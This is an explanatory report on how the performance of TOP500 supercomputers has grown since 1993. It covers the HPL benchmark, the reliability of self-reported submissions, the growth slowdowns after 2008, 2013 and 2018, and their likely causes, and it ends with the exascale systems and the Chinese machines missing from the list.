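# Growth of TOP500 supercomputer performance since 1993

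## What does the TOP500 list measure?

The TOP500 lists the 500 fastest supercomputers among those that their owners or makers submit. It has appeared twice a year since June 1993 and ranks every machine on one benchmark, High-Performance Linpack (HPL), which times the solution of a large system of linear equations. Speed is given in flop/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications) per second, with the prefixes tera for 10^12, peta for 10^15 and exa for 10^18. The fastest machine in the 68th edition, published on November 16, 2026, is LineShine in Shenzhen, China, at 2.198 exaflop/s (TOP500, 2026). In *Green HPC*, Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) call the list the most comprehensive and reliable source on how high-end computers have developed over thirty years. Its reliability depends on what HPL measures and on who submits machines.

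### Origin

Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim began publishing supercomputer statistics in 1986. He recalls in *The TOP500 Project of the Universities Mannheim and Tennessee* that these were counts of installed vector systems, machines that apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. At first a count was enough, because only a few companies, such as Cray, Fujitsu and NEC, built these machines. By the end of the decade, smaller vector computers and massively parallel computers, which join many processors, had come on the market. According to *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* (Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues, 2015), counting systems of such different sizes no longer produced meaningful data.

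Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier needed a definition of "supercomputer" that applied to any architecture, with a threshold that rose as computers got faster. After trying out metrics for two years, they decided to define supercomputers as the 500 most powerful systems in the world. They based the number on their own market surveys, which, according to Strohmaier in *TOP500 List's Twice-Yearly Snapshots of World's Fastest Supercomputers Develop Into Big Picture*, showed more than 500 but fewer than 1,000 major vector systems in use.

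They also wanted measured speeds, since manufacturers' estimates were often outlandish and sometimes described machines that did not work. They chose Linpack because it had by far the most results. The main rival, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, came closer to real applications but had enough results to rank only 40 percent of the systems. Linpack had become a benchmark more or less by accident. The computer scientist Jack Dongarra and his co-workers had written a software package for linear equations, and its 1979 manual included an appendix with timings for a 100-by-100 problem on 23 computers.

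### How HPL produces a score

The operator starts by choosing n, the number of equations and of unknowns. The coefficients form an n-by-n matrix, A, and each takes 64 bits (8 bytes), so the matrix occupies 8n² bytes. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends the largest n whose matrix fits in memory, and gives 80 percent of memory as a rule of thumb. Computers score higher on large problems because the arithmetic grows with n³ and the data only with n², so the processors do more arithmetic on each number they fetch.

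HPL then fills A with pseudo-random numbers and solves Ax = b by LU factorisation with partial pivoting. This means rewriting A as the product of two triangular matrices, swapping rows along the way to limit rounding errors, and then finding the unknowns one after another by substitution. The program checks that the solution satisfies the equations to within rounding error. Finally it works out the speed:

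speed = (2n³/3 + 2n²) / time in seconds

The numerator comes from the formula alone. Nobody counts the operations that the processors actually perform.

For example, SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, a guide for a student cluster competition, shows the output of a small run with n = 102,144 that took 514.92 seconds. The matrix has 10.4 billion entries and fills about 83 gigabytes. The formula gives 7.105 × 10^14 operations, of which the n² term contributes only 2 × 10^10. Dividing by the time gives 1.38 × 10^12 operations per second, or 1.38 teraflop/s, which matches the printed score.

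Solving the same formula for time gives the length of LineShine's record run. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) lists n as 37,647,359 and the machine's memory as roughly 13 petabytes. The matrix alone would fill 11.3 petabytes of that memory. The operation count is 3.56 × 10^22, so at 2.198 exaflop/s the run must have lasted about four and a half hours.

Two rules keep scores comparable across decades. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* requires full 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 decimal digits, and excludes programs that solve the system in lower precision and then refine the answer. (LineShine reaches 7.92 exaflop/s on a separate benchmark that permits 16-bit arithmetic, but that result doesn't affect its rank.) The page also excludes faster algorithms such as Strassen's method, which multiplies large matrices with fewer operations than the textbook procedure.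 The formula credits every run with 2n³/3 operations, so a site that used Strassen's method would finish sooner and receive a score higher than the speed its hardware reached.

Operators may still tune the program, for instance by changing the size of the matrix blocks it works on, but they cannot raise their score by using a better algorithm. A doubling on the list therefore means that a machine does the same prescribed arithmetic twice as fast. Users who also adopted a better algorithm have gained more than the list records. The editors accept this and say that the TOP500 cannot be used to study algorithmic progress.

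A machine's Rmax is the best speed it reaches on HPL. The list also gives Rpeak, the theoretical maximum, calculated as operations per clock cycle times cycles per second times the number of processors. In TOP500's example, an Intel Itanium 2 chip completes 4 operations per cycle at 1.5 gigahertz, so its peak is 6 gigaflop/s.

The gap between Rmax and Rpeak can decide a ranking. In the June 2026 data file (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026), LineShine ranks first, reaching 80 percent of its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, would lead a list ordered by Rpeak, at 2.821 exaflop/s, but it reaches only 64 percent of that peak. Aurora, in fourth place, reaches 51 percent.

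### Three series and one conversion

Three numbers from each edition make up the growth record, and Strohmaier and Meuer (2003), in *Supercomputing*, already plotted all three together:

- Aggregate performance is the sum of the Rmax values of all 500 systems.
- The No. 1 series is the Rmax of the fastest system.
- The entry level is the Rmax of the system in 500th place.

The Chinese news article *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026) reports that on the November 2026 list the 500 systems total 19.57 exaflop/s, the No. 1 system reaches 2.198 exaflop/s and the last system reaches 2.857 petaflop/s. The top machine is about 770 times as fast as the last one and supplies 11 percent of the total. The No. 1 figure can stay the same for years and then jump when one large project finishes, whereas the entry level depends on hundreds of ordinary purchases. Some studies use the average of the 500 systems,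 which grows at the same rate as the aggregate because it is the aggregate divided by 500.

The annual growth factor, g, is the number by which performance multiplies in a year, and the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln g. If g is 1.4 (40 percent annual growth), performance doubles in about 2.1 years and rises 29-fold in ten years. If g is 1.9, it doubles in 13 months and rises about 610-fold in ten years.

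Comparisons with Moore's law, the observation that chips improve exponentially, depend on the doubling time used. Strohmaier takes the law to mean a doubling every 18 months, or growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, while Benhari and colleagues take it to mean a doubling every two years, or 1.41 a year. Supercomputer performance that grows at a rate between these two is slower than Moore's law by Strohmaier's definition but faster by that of Benhari and colleagues.

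### Who submits

Machines are not added to the list automatically. TOP500 asks submitters for each system's maker, site, processors and memory, and they vouch for the details to the best of their knowledge. The editors cross-check their sources, contact a random sample of sites, and reserve the right to verify results and exclude any machine whose main purpose is a high rank. Benhari and colleagues nevertheless describe the results as self-reported "with almost no independent checks". A few entries were not measured on the listed machine. TOP500's description of its method mentions interpolating between two measured system sizes, and using the figure for the next smaller system when no data arrived.

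Machines missing from the list are probably a bigger problem than wrong numbers. Strohmaier told Berkeley Lab that at first only those confident of ranking well submitted data. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around*, on the November 2025 edition, reports that China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois do not submit results, even when they run HPL while setting up a machine. The TOP500 data give LineShine's installation year as 2025, but it first appeared on the list in June 2026. Benhari and colleagues judge that the list was fairly exhaustive in its early years but has become less so over the past decade, mainly because most of the large cloud companies' clusters are missing.

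The list is a non-random sample of the world's supercomputers. Adding a missing machine could raise the aggregate performance, the No. 1 figure or the entry level, but could never lower them. If the submitted results are honest, all three series are therefore lower bounds on the true worldwide values. Their growth rates are accurate if the share of performance missing from the list stays constant, and too low if that share rises.

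### Does Linpack flatter machines?

Critics have long objected that real programs run far below the speeds on the list. Strohmaier and colleagues tested this in 2015 by comparing the speed of each year's Gordon Bell Prize winner from 1993 to 2014 with the Rmax of that November's No. 1 system. The prize is awarded annually for outstanding scientific applications on supercomputers. The winning applications averaged 50 percent of Rmax, or 45 percent without the obvious outliers, and rarely fell below 25 percent. Their speeds grew by a factor of 1.85 a year, compared with 1.89 for the No. 1 systems. The two series had a correlation of 0.99 on a logarithmic scale.

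Both series rose more than 250,000-fold over the period, and almost any two quantities that rise that much will correlate strongly, so the growth factors are better evidence than the correlation. Compounded over 21 years, a factor of 1.85 gives roughly a third less growth than one of 1.89, which is a small difference beside such a rise. The editors also found that the ratio of application speed to Rmax was only 10 to 20 percent higher in the first decade than in the last.

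Experts tune prize-winning codes for one machine, so a typical application presumably reaches less than the half of Rmax that these codes achieve. But an application can also exceed Rmax. The 2014 entry, a simulation of the Milky Way, ran at 24.77 petaflop/s on Titan, which has an Rmax of 17.59 petaflop/s.

Supercomputers perform at much lower levels on a second benchmark, High-Performance Conjugate Gradients (HPCG). It uses the conjugate gradient method, an iterative procedure, to solve sparse systems, in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. Each number fetched from memory is used in only a few operations, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for data. HPL hardly tests memory performance, and the editors say that Linpack is very insensitive to it. The table uses the June 2026 results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026).

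| System (HPL rank) | HPL, petaflop/s | HPCG, petaflop/s | HPCG as share of HPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (1) | 2,198 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan (2) | 1,809 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
| Frontier (3) | 1,353 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora (4) | 1,012 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku (9) | 442 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Some real applications run at about 1 percent of Rmax, as HPCG does, even though the Gordon Bell results are far higher. Dongarra describes a simulation of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons, that reached 24.44 petaflop/s on 18,432 of LineShine's roughly 22,700 nodes. That is close to the machine's HPCG score and about 1 percent of its Rmax. Rmax is therefore a poor guide to how fast a given program will run. The program may reach half of Rmax or a hundredth of it, depending on how heavily it uses memory.

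Performance trends depend less on the choice of benchmark than rankings do, though not in every case. The editors expected that another broad benchmark would reorder some machines but leave long-run growth rates unchanged. Benhari and colleagues compared the TOP500 and HPCG rankings from November 2018 to November 2022. For the 15 best systems on each list, Rmax rose 4.75-fold and HPCG performance rose 5.03-fold, which supports the editors' expectation. For the single best system on each, the increases differed more, at 7.68-fold for Rmax and 5.47-fold for HPCG.

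The No. 1 series is less reliable than the others because one unusual machine can change the result. On HPL, LineShine is five times as fast as Fugaku, a Japanese system from 2020, but on HPCG it is only 1.4 times as fast. It is about 1.6 times as fast as Frontier, a 2021 system, on both benchmarks.

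## How fast has listed performance grown, and when did it slow?

Aggregate performance of the 500 listed systems grew by a factor of about 1.84 a year from June 1993 to June 2013, and has grown by a factor of about 1.40 a year since. Growth in the entry level slowed earlier, in 2008, and again at some point after June 2018.

Eight editions are enough to show this. The values for June 1993 come from Strohmaier's *Highlights of the 51st TOP500 List* (2018). Those for 2008 to June 2026 come from the summary pages, titled *Highlights*, that TOP500 published with its editions in 2008, 2013, 2014, 2018 and 2026. Those for November 2026 come from a Russian news report, ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), and match the figures in 翁's article. The prefix giga stands for 10^9.

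| Edition | Aggregate | No. 1 system | Entry level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 1.17 teraflop/s | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 0.422 gigaflop/s |
| June 2008 | 11.7 petaflop/s | 1.026 petaflop/s | 9.0 teraflop/s |
| November 2012 | 162 petaflop/s | 17.59 petaflop/s | 76.5 teraflop/s |
| June 2013 | 223 petaflop/s | 33.86 petaflop/s | 96.6 teraflop/s |
| June 2014 | 274 petaflop/s | 33.86 petaflop/s | 133.7 teraflop/s |
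| June 2018 | 1.22 exaflop/s | 122.3 petaflop/s | 716 teraflop/s |
| June 2026 | 18.73 exaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.662 petaflop/s |
| November 2026 | 19.57 exaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s |

According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, the first No. 1 was a 1,024-processor CM-5 that the company Thinking Machines built for Los Alamos National Laboratory. LineShine is about 37 million times as fast. Even today's last-place machine is about 2,400 times as fast as all 500 machines of June 1993 combined.

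### The aggregate before and after June 2013

To get the annual growth factor for a period, divide the end value by the start value and take the root for the number of years. For the aggregate, the twenty years to June 2013 give

((223 × 10^15) / (1.17 × 10^12))^(1/20) = 190,600^(1/20) = 1.84

and the 13.4 years from June 2013 to November 2026 give

((19.57 × 10^18) / (223 × 10^15))^(1/13.4) = 87.8^(1/13.4) = 1.40

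The doubling time of aggregate performance rose from just under 14 months before June 2013 to 25 months afterward. Until then, performance grew faster than Moore's law, whether the law is defined as doubling every 18 months or every two years. Since then, growth has been slower than the 18-month version and roughly equal to the two-year version.

Growth slowed abruptly, with the aggregate rising by 81 percent in the year to June 2013 and by 23 percent in the year after. Moving the split from June 2013 to a nearby date makes little difference to the growth rates, even though a very large Chinese machine, Tianhe-2, entered the list in that edition and supplied 34 of the 61 petaflop/s that the aggregate gained in six months. The annual growth factors before and after the split are 1.84 and 1.41 for a split at November 2012, when Tianhe-2 was not yet listed, and 1.80 and 1.41 for a split at June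 2014.

Since the break, annual growth has varied around a factor of 1.40 without a clear trend. Benhari and colleagues calculated that the list's aggregate performance grew 7.07-fold from November 2010 to November 2014, 4.58-fold over the next four years and 3.44-fold over the four years to November 2022. These are annual factors of 1.63, 1.46 and 1.36. The rate fell from each period to the next, but the first period straddles the break, and growth has picked up since the last one. TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) gives the aggregate for November 2010 as 43.7 petaflop/s, and multiplying that by the three ratios gives 4.87 exaflop/s for November 2022. From that level, the aggregate has grown by a factor of 1.42 a year in the four years since.

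The change from one edition to the next is a much poorer guide to the trend. The aggregate rose 25 percent between November 2025 and June 2026, then 4.4 percent between June and November 2026. LineShine alone accounts for 2.2 of the 3.7 exaflop/s added in June, and no machine of that size was added in November.

### If the old rate had held

Had the aggregate kept growing at its pre-2013 rate, it would now stand at

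223 petaflop/s × 1.84^13.4 ≈ 780 exaflop/s

The projected total, calculated with the unrounded growth factor, is about 40 times the actual figure. The average machine on a list with that total would reach about 1.6 exaflop/s, a speed that only LineShine and El Capitan exceed today. At El Capitan's efficiency of 60.94 gigaflop/s per watt, the 500 machines would draw about 13 gigawatts while running HPL.

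The factor of 40 is uncertain, because small differences in the assumed annual growth rate compound over 13 years. Rounding the rate from 1.84 down to 1.8 lowers the factor to 30. Splitting the record at June 2014 lowers it to 21, because a slow year then counts as part of the old trend. Using the rate of 1.91 that Strohmaier and colleagues fitted to the years before 2008 raises it to 67. The factor also depends on the end date. It rose from 32 in June 2026 to 40 in November, because the old trend would have added 29 percent in those five months. A fair estimate is that the listed total is between 20 and 70 times lower than the old trend implies.

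### The entry level slowed first

By June 2014, TOP500 had noticed that growth at the bottom of the list had slowed. Entry-level performance had grown by 90 percent a year from 1994 to 2008, but by only 55 percent a year since then. Aggregate performance had lagged behind its historical growth only in the two most recent editions. The growth factors below, calculated from the endpoints of each period, also show the entry level slowing before the aggregate.

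| Period | Aggregate | No. 1 system | Entry level |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 to June 2008 | 1.85 | 1.92 | 1.94 |
| June 2008 to June 2013 | 1.80 | 2.01 | 1.61 |
| June 2013 to June 2018 | 1.40 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| June 2018 to November 2026 | 1.39 | 1.41 | 1.18 |

Between 2008 and 2013, growth in entry-level performance had already slowed, but growth in aggregate performance barely had. TOP500 attributes this to very large new systems, which made up for weaker growth lower on the list. The speed of the No. 1 system doubled every year over that period, and by June 2013 Tianhe-2 alone supplied 15 percent of the aggregate.

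Splitting the record at June 2008 slightly exaggerates the slowdown. The entry level jumped from 5.9 to 9.0 teraflop/s in that edition, which raises the growth rate before it and lowers the rate after it. From June 2008 to June 2014 the entry level grew by a factor of 1.57 a year, close to TOP500's 55 percent. Starting from November 2007 instead gives 1.61. Both rates are far below the 1.94 of the earlier years.

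The 55 percent rate lasted roughly until 2018. The entry level grew by 52 percent a year from June 2014 to June 2018, but has since grown by only 18 percent a year, a rate that doubles it every 4.2 years. The most recent rise, 7.3 percent in five months, is also equivalent to about 18 percent a year. The endpoints cannot show exactly when the rate fell, or whether it fell all at once.

If growth of 55 percent a year had continued after June 2014, a machine would now need about 31 petaflop/s to make the list, nearly eleven times the actual threshold. That performance would rank in the top 100 of the actual list, where 22.74 petaflop/s is currently enough for 100th place, according to ServerNews.

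This second slowdown does not appear in the aggregate, which grew at almost the same rate before and after June 2018. The list has therefore become much more unequal. The average system was 3.4 times as fast as the last one in June 2018 and 13.7 times as fast in November 2026. Because the aggregate has grown 39 percent a year since 2018 and the last system 18 percent, any growth rate quoted for "supercomputers" over this period needs to specify which machines it covers.

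The No. 1 system's annual growth factor fell from 1.94 in the twenty years to June 2013 to 1.36 since then. Its performance rises in jumps too large to show when growth slowed. The later factor is 1.41 if measured from Titan, the No. 1 system of November 2012, instead of Tianhe-2, which replaced it seven months later. Over the four-year periods that Benhari and colleagues used, the No. 1 system's annual growth factor fell from 1.91 to 1.44, then rose to 1.66, while the growth of the whole list fell throughout.

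### How the published fits compare

Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the performance of the No. 1 system, the last system and the average, and found that all three grew by a factor of 1.91 a year until 2008. Calculating growth from only the first and last editions in that period gives fairly similar factors of 1.85 to 1.94, whereas the fits use every edition. They found that the last system's growth slowed to a factor of 1.55 a year after 2008, and that the average slowed similarly from 2013.

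They also compared growth over 11 years, which was about 1,000-fold at the pre-2008 rate but would be only about 100-fold at the later rate. The 100-fold figure was extrapolated from a few years of data and proved too high. The aggregate grows about 40-fold in 11 years at its rate since 2013, and the entry level about sixfold at its rate since 2018. A chart in Strohmaier's 2018 slides marks 11, 15 and 20 years as times for 1,000-fold growth. The 20-year figure corresponds to a factor of 1.41 a year, close to the aggregate's growth rate since 2013.

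Benhari and colleagues place a clear break in the second half of 2013, in agreement with TOP500. They also report that performance has doubled every 1.87 years on average since the list began, slightly faster than their version of Moore's law. That rate, a factor of 1.45 a year, is harder to reconcile with the record. Over the 29.4 years from June 1993 to November 2022, it would give fewer than 16 doublings, or a rise of about 54,000-fold. Aggregate performance actually doubled 22 times, or once every 1.34 years, and rose about 4.2 million-fold.

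So a doubling time of 1.87 years cannot describe the whole period. It is much closer to the pace after the break, which the paper describes as very close to Moore's law. The figure may be an average of doubling times from separate intervals, though the paper does not set out the calculation. Slow intervals weigh heavily in such an average. For instance, growth of 4.4 percent in five months corresponds to a doubling time of 6.7 years, and one interval like that can outweigh several fast ones.

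Even a correctly calculated average growth rate for the whole period would mislead, because growth was faster in the first part of the record than in the second. An exponential curve through the aggregates of June 1993 and November 2026 grows by a factor of 1.64 a year, which matches neither part. It gives 25 petaflop/s for June 2013, when the actual aggregate was nine times as high. Over the next ten years it predicts 145-fold growth, whereas the rate since 2013 would give about 29-fold, so the choice between these rates affects a forecast far more than the second decimal place of either.

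### A forecast from June 2013

Forecasts that extend recent growth can go wrong when growth slows. The Register's *Top500* (2013), published just as the slowdown began, reported that the aggregate had risen from 123 to 162 to 223 petaflop/s in a year, and expected it to reach an exaflop/s "in about two years" at that pace. This was a little optimistic even if the pace had held. At 81 percent a year, growing from 223 to 1,000 petaflop/s takes 2.5 years, until the end of 2015.

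In November 2017 the aggregate was still only 845 petaflop/s. It passed an exaflop/s in June 2018, reaching 1.22 exaflop/s five years after the forecast, but TOP500 noted that growth was still well below the trend that had held until 2013. The pace that The Register extrapolated matched the average of the previous twenty years, but it ended with the edition that the article was reporting on.

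## Why did growth slow, and what did exascale machines change?

Growth slowed mainly because buyers added processors to their machines more slowly than before. The reasons for this are less certain, but weaker gains from new chips and rising power use probably both contributed. Exascale systems, which reach at least one exaflop/s on HPL, first appeared on the list in 2022, and there are now five. Since then, they have raised the annual growth of aggregate performance from about 34 to about 42 percent, which is half the rate of the list's first twenty years.

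### Speed per socket and number of sockets

A socket holds one processor chip, which may contain many cores, the units that carry out instructions. A machine's speed is its speed per socket times its number of sockets, so its growth factor is the product of the growth factors of those two quantities. Strohmaier and colleagues estimated both factors in 2015 from the new systems on each edition of the list. They left out vector machines and machines with accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic in place of the main processors.

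| Annual growth factor | Before 2008 | After 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per socket | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| Number of sockets | 1.29 | 1.07 |
| Product of the two | 1.87 | 1.55 |
| Observed on the list | 1.91 | 1.55 (last system) |

Speed per socket kept growing by 45 percent a year even after individual cores had stopped getting much faster, because chipmakers put more cores on each chip. Overall growth slowed because annual growth in the number of sockets fell from 29 percent, enough to multiply the number by 13 in a decade, to 7 percent, which only doubles it.

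The product matches the growth of the last system after 2008, but the aggregate grew much faster until 2013. The sample cannot explain the difference because it excludes systems with accelerators, and some of the largest machines of those years had them, including Titan and Tianhe-2. The same rules would exclude most of today's list, since ServerNews reports that 291 of the 500 systems had accelerators in November 2026. The calculation shows that the number of sockets per machine began growing more slowly, but it doesn't explain why.

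### The end of Dennard scaling

In a 2019 conference talk reported by The Next Platform, Strohmaier blamed the slowdown on the end of Dennard scaling. Under Dennard scaling, smaller transistors could run faster without using more power per square millimetre of chip.

The power that a chip uses for switching is proportional to N × C × V² × f, where N is the number of transistors, C the capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If a chipmaker shrinks every dimension by a factor k, then k² times as many transistors fit in the same area. C and V each fall by k, and f can rise by k. The power used by that area changes by

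k² × (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1

so it stays the same while the clock runs faster. Once V can fall no further, the 1/k² term disappears and power rises by k². It then doubles each time the transistors shrink by a factor of 1.4.

The Next Platform dates the breakdown to between 2005 and 2007, when current leaking through very small transistors made chips overheat. Kogge and Resnick (2014), in *Yearly Update*, date it to 2004, when voltages stopped falling and chips became too hot for inexpensive cooling. In their data on the ten fastest systems, clock rates levelled off after 2004 and the number of cores per socket began growing by a factor of about 1.3 a year. HPL performance still grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year throughout, because the total number of cores rose steeply.

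Strohmaier attributes the delay to different reactions from two groups of buyers. Companies, which own many of the machines near the bottom of the list, are the most sensitive to price. They postponed purchases or bought smaller systems when new chips offered less improvement for the money, so growth at the entry level slowed almost at once. National laboratories have fairly stable annual budgets. They saved for an extra year or two and bought larger machines, which kept the aggregate growing until about 2013.

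Delaying purchases to save for larger machines could only help for a while. A laboratory that buys every four years instead of every three can spend a third more on each machine, but it must lengthen the interval again to get another such increase. The Next Platform suggests that the move to accelerators also gave large machines a one-time gain in the same years.

### What the two accounts establish

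Both accounts attribute the slowdown at the bottom of the list to buyers choosing smaller machines than the old trend required. They are harder to reconcile on processors. Strohmaier's 2019 explanation depends on disappointing chips, but in the 2015 data, speed per socket grew at the same rate before and after 2008.

HPL itself may explain the difference, because it benefits from extra cores much more than most software does. Doubling a chip's clock speed reliably doubles the speed of a program, whereas doubling the number of cores usually gives less. A company could therefore find a new chip poor value even though HPL scores had risen as fast as ever.

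That is plausible, but neither account includes the prices or budgets needed to test it. The break in 2008 also coincided with a recession. Growth stayed slow long after the economy recovered, so the recession is unlikely to be the main cause, though it may have started the change. In *TOP500 Meanderings*, an article for the list's own website, Feldman (2017) thought the slowdown had no definitive cause.

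### Power limits

Feldman considered power a major limit on machine size. The highest power draw of any listed system rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. (He wrote kilowatts, which must be a mistake, since he also wrote that the largest machines use tens of megawatts.) A site that reaches the limit of its power supply has to build a larger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent capacity elsewhere.

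Sustaining the faster growth rate would have required much more power. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) found that the best efficiency on the list rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, about 31 percent a year. If all machines had improved at that rate, aggregate performance growth of 84 percent a year would have required 40 percent more power every year, and 30 times as much after ten years. Growth of 40 percent a year would require only about 7 percent more power annually.

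Energy efficiency has improved little since 2023. The most efficient system in June 2026, KAIROS in Toulouse, reached 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt according to TOP500, only 12 percent above the 2023 record. If efficiency keeps improving this slowly, even 40 percent annual growth in performance will require rapidly rising power.

Power is a better explanation for the slowdown in aggregate performance than for the slowdown in entry-level performance. Feldman noted that power use had grown less in the middle of the list than at the top, and a machine near the bottom draws little enough power that a site can usually supply it.

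### Fewer new machines

Turnover is the number of systems on an edition that were not on the previous one. It averaged about 190 until 2012, according to Strohmaier and colleagues. By November 2020 it had fallen to its lowest level since the list began, TOP500 (2020) reported. Benhari and colleagues count about 100 new systems a year since then, or 50 per edition. The November 2026 edition had only 27, which TOP500 calls the lowest number ever "by a wide margin". Replacing the whole list would take 16 months at 190 new systems per edition, and more than nine years at 27.

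Machines have also grown older. The Next Platform reports that the average time systems had spent on the list was historically 7.6 months and rose to more than 15 months between 2008 and 2013. Strohmaier and colleagues give an average age of 1.26 years, also about 15 months, for the period of high turnover. Their figure includes the time between installation and first listing, so the two similar figures do not show that age stayed constant.

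Keeping machines in service longer directly explains only part of the lost performance. If the average machine becomes two years older, the list falls two years behind. At the old growth rate of 1.84 times per year, that lowers total performance by a factor of 1.84², or about 3.4. Total performance is about 40 times below the old trend, so this effect would leave a factor of about 12 unexplained.

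Low turnover may also exaggerate the decline in purchases, because some owners no longer submit their machines. ServeTheHome's *November 2023 Top500 New Systems Analysis* (2023) describes waning interest among submitters over several years. In the November 2023 list, 9 of the top 25 systems were new, compared with only 8 percent of the other 475. In the years before 2022, some buyers also held back their budgets until exascale technology was ready, according to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*. More recently, AI data centres have been absorbing new hardware, according to Shilov's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

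### The five exascale systems

The top ten did not change between June and November 2026, so the scores and power figures in TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) apply to both editions. The years below are when each machine first reached one exaflop/s on the list.

| System | Year | HPL, exaflop/s | Power, megawatts | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier (United States) | 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | AMD processors and GPUs |
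| Aurora (United States) | 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | Intel processors and GPUs |
| El Capitan (United States) | 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | AMD processors and GPUs |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | Nvidia chips combining processor and GPU |
| LineShine (China) | 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | Chinese LX2 processors, no GPUs |

Exascale systems vary widely in energy efficiency. JUPITER Booster, which TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists as the first exascale system outside the United States, uses 15.8 megawatts to reach one exaflop/s. Aurora needs about two and a half times as much power for nearly the same score.

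LineShine is the only one of the five without accelerators. Cozma (2026) reports in *TOP500 at ISC’26* that each LX2 processor has 304 cores, peaks at 60.3 teraflop/s and draws 690 watts. LineShine's 13.8 million cores therefore make up 45,360 processors, which would draw about 31 of its 42 megawatts. Benhari and colleagues cite an earlier projection that only machines mixing different kinds of processor would reach exascale, using up to 100 megawatts. LineShine reached more than twice exascale speed with one kind of processor and less than half the projected maximum power.

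### Exascale forecasts

Frontier arrived later than first planned but came close to the original power target. Geist (2016), in *Are Killer Apps Killing Exascale?*, recounts how the American target date slipped from 2018, set in 2009, to 2020 and then to 2023. TOP500 editor Horst Simon was already giving talks in 2013 on why nobody would reach exascale by 2020, as he explained in TOP500's *"No Exascale for You!" An Interview with Berkeley Lab's Horst Simon*. He was right, as Frontier passed the threshold in May 2022, four years after the original target and a year before the revised target of 2023.

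Power forecasts were high because they were based on older technology. The white paper *Exascale Research* (2011) describes a 2008 study for DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which an exascale machine was designed from the technology expected in 2015. The machine would have drawn nearly 70 megawatts, had little memory and failed about every 40 minutes. A more detailed analysis by Kogge raised the power estimate to more than 400 megawatts.

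Titan's technology would need about 455 megawatts at exascale, close to Kogge's estimate. Titan used 8 megawatts to reach almost 18 petaflop/s, and an exaflop/s is about 57 times as fast. The Register (2013) reported 144 megawatts because it mistakenly multiplied Titan's power by 18 instead of 57.

Designers considered 20 megawatts the affordable limit. Frontier's first exascale score was 1.102 exaflop/s at 52.23 gigaflop/s per watt, according to TOP500's *ORNL’s Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022). That works out to 21.1 megawatts, or 19.1 megawatts per exaflop/s. This efficiency, about 24 times Titan's, made the power target achievable, but the technology took longer than planners had hoped.

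### Why the exascale machines did not restore the old rate

Together the five systems reach 7.37 exaflop/s, or 38 percent of the November 2026 aggregate. They account for 6.3 of the 14.7 exaflop/s that the aggregate has gained since November 2022, with Frontier contributing only the improvement in its score. The aggregate grew by a factor of 1.42 a year over those four years, compared with 1.34 without the five systems.

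Very large machines also held much of the list's aggregate performance before growth slowed. Tianhe-2 and Titan held 23 percent in June 2013, compared with 20 percent for LineShine and El Capitan today. A new leader has to be much faster than the old one just to keep the same share of a growing total. The growth rate would rise permanently only if the largest machines' share kept rising or the rest of the list also grew faster.

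Returning to the old growth rate of 84 percent a year would require adding 16.4 exaflop/s in the next year. That is equivalent to seven and a half machines like LineShine, together drawing more than 300 megawatts. The following year would require almost twice as many. National laboratories cannot buy machines at that pace. Geist says American government centres replace their leading machines every four to five years.

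### Missing Chinese machines

Growth on the list might also have slowed because some fast machines are not submitted. China is the clearest case. *TOP500: El Cap Stays on Top* (insideHPC, 2025) reported that the country was known to have several exascale-class systems but no longer took part in the list. Those systems have no TOP500 scores, so their combined speed is uncertain.

The number of listed Chinese systems fell from 227 in November 2019 (CDRinfo) to 30 in June 2026 (*TOP500 June 2026*, 2026) and 18 that November (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026). LineShine's debut in June did not lead to a general return of Chinese systems to the list. The new Chinese entries in November included a China Telecom cloud system, but TOP500 says no other big Chinese system was reported.

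The list's aggregate performance rose by 31 percent between November 2025 and November 2026, from 14.99 to 19.57 exaflop/s. LineShine supplied 48 percent of that increase, and without it the aggregate would have grown by 16 percent. Because LineShine dates from 2025, part of the year's growth may reflect the decision to submit an existing machine.

Missing Chinese machines matter much less over longer periods. They cannot have caused the breaks in 2008 and 2013, because Chinese participation was still growing in 2019 and Chinese machines led the list as late as 2017. Counting them also would not close the gap that has opened since. Five unlisted machines as fast as LineShine would add 11 exaflop/s to today's total but raise its annual growth factor since June 2013 only from 1.40 to 1.44.

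Chinese withdrawal could explain more of the second slowdown in the entry level, after 2018, because many ordinary Chinese systems have disappeared from the list. As a rough test, suppose that 187 missing systems were all faster than the 313th system on the June 2026 list, which reached 4.66 petaflop/s. That system would then rank 500th, and the entry level would be 4.66 petaflop/s instead of 2.66. The entry level would have grown by 26 percent a year since June 2018 instead of 18 percent, but this is still only half the 52 percent a year of the preceding four years.

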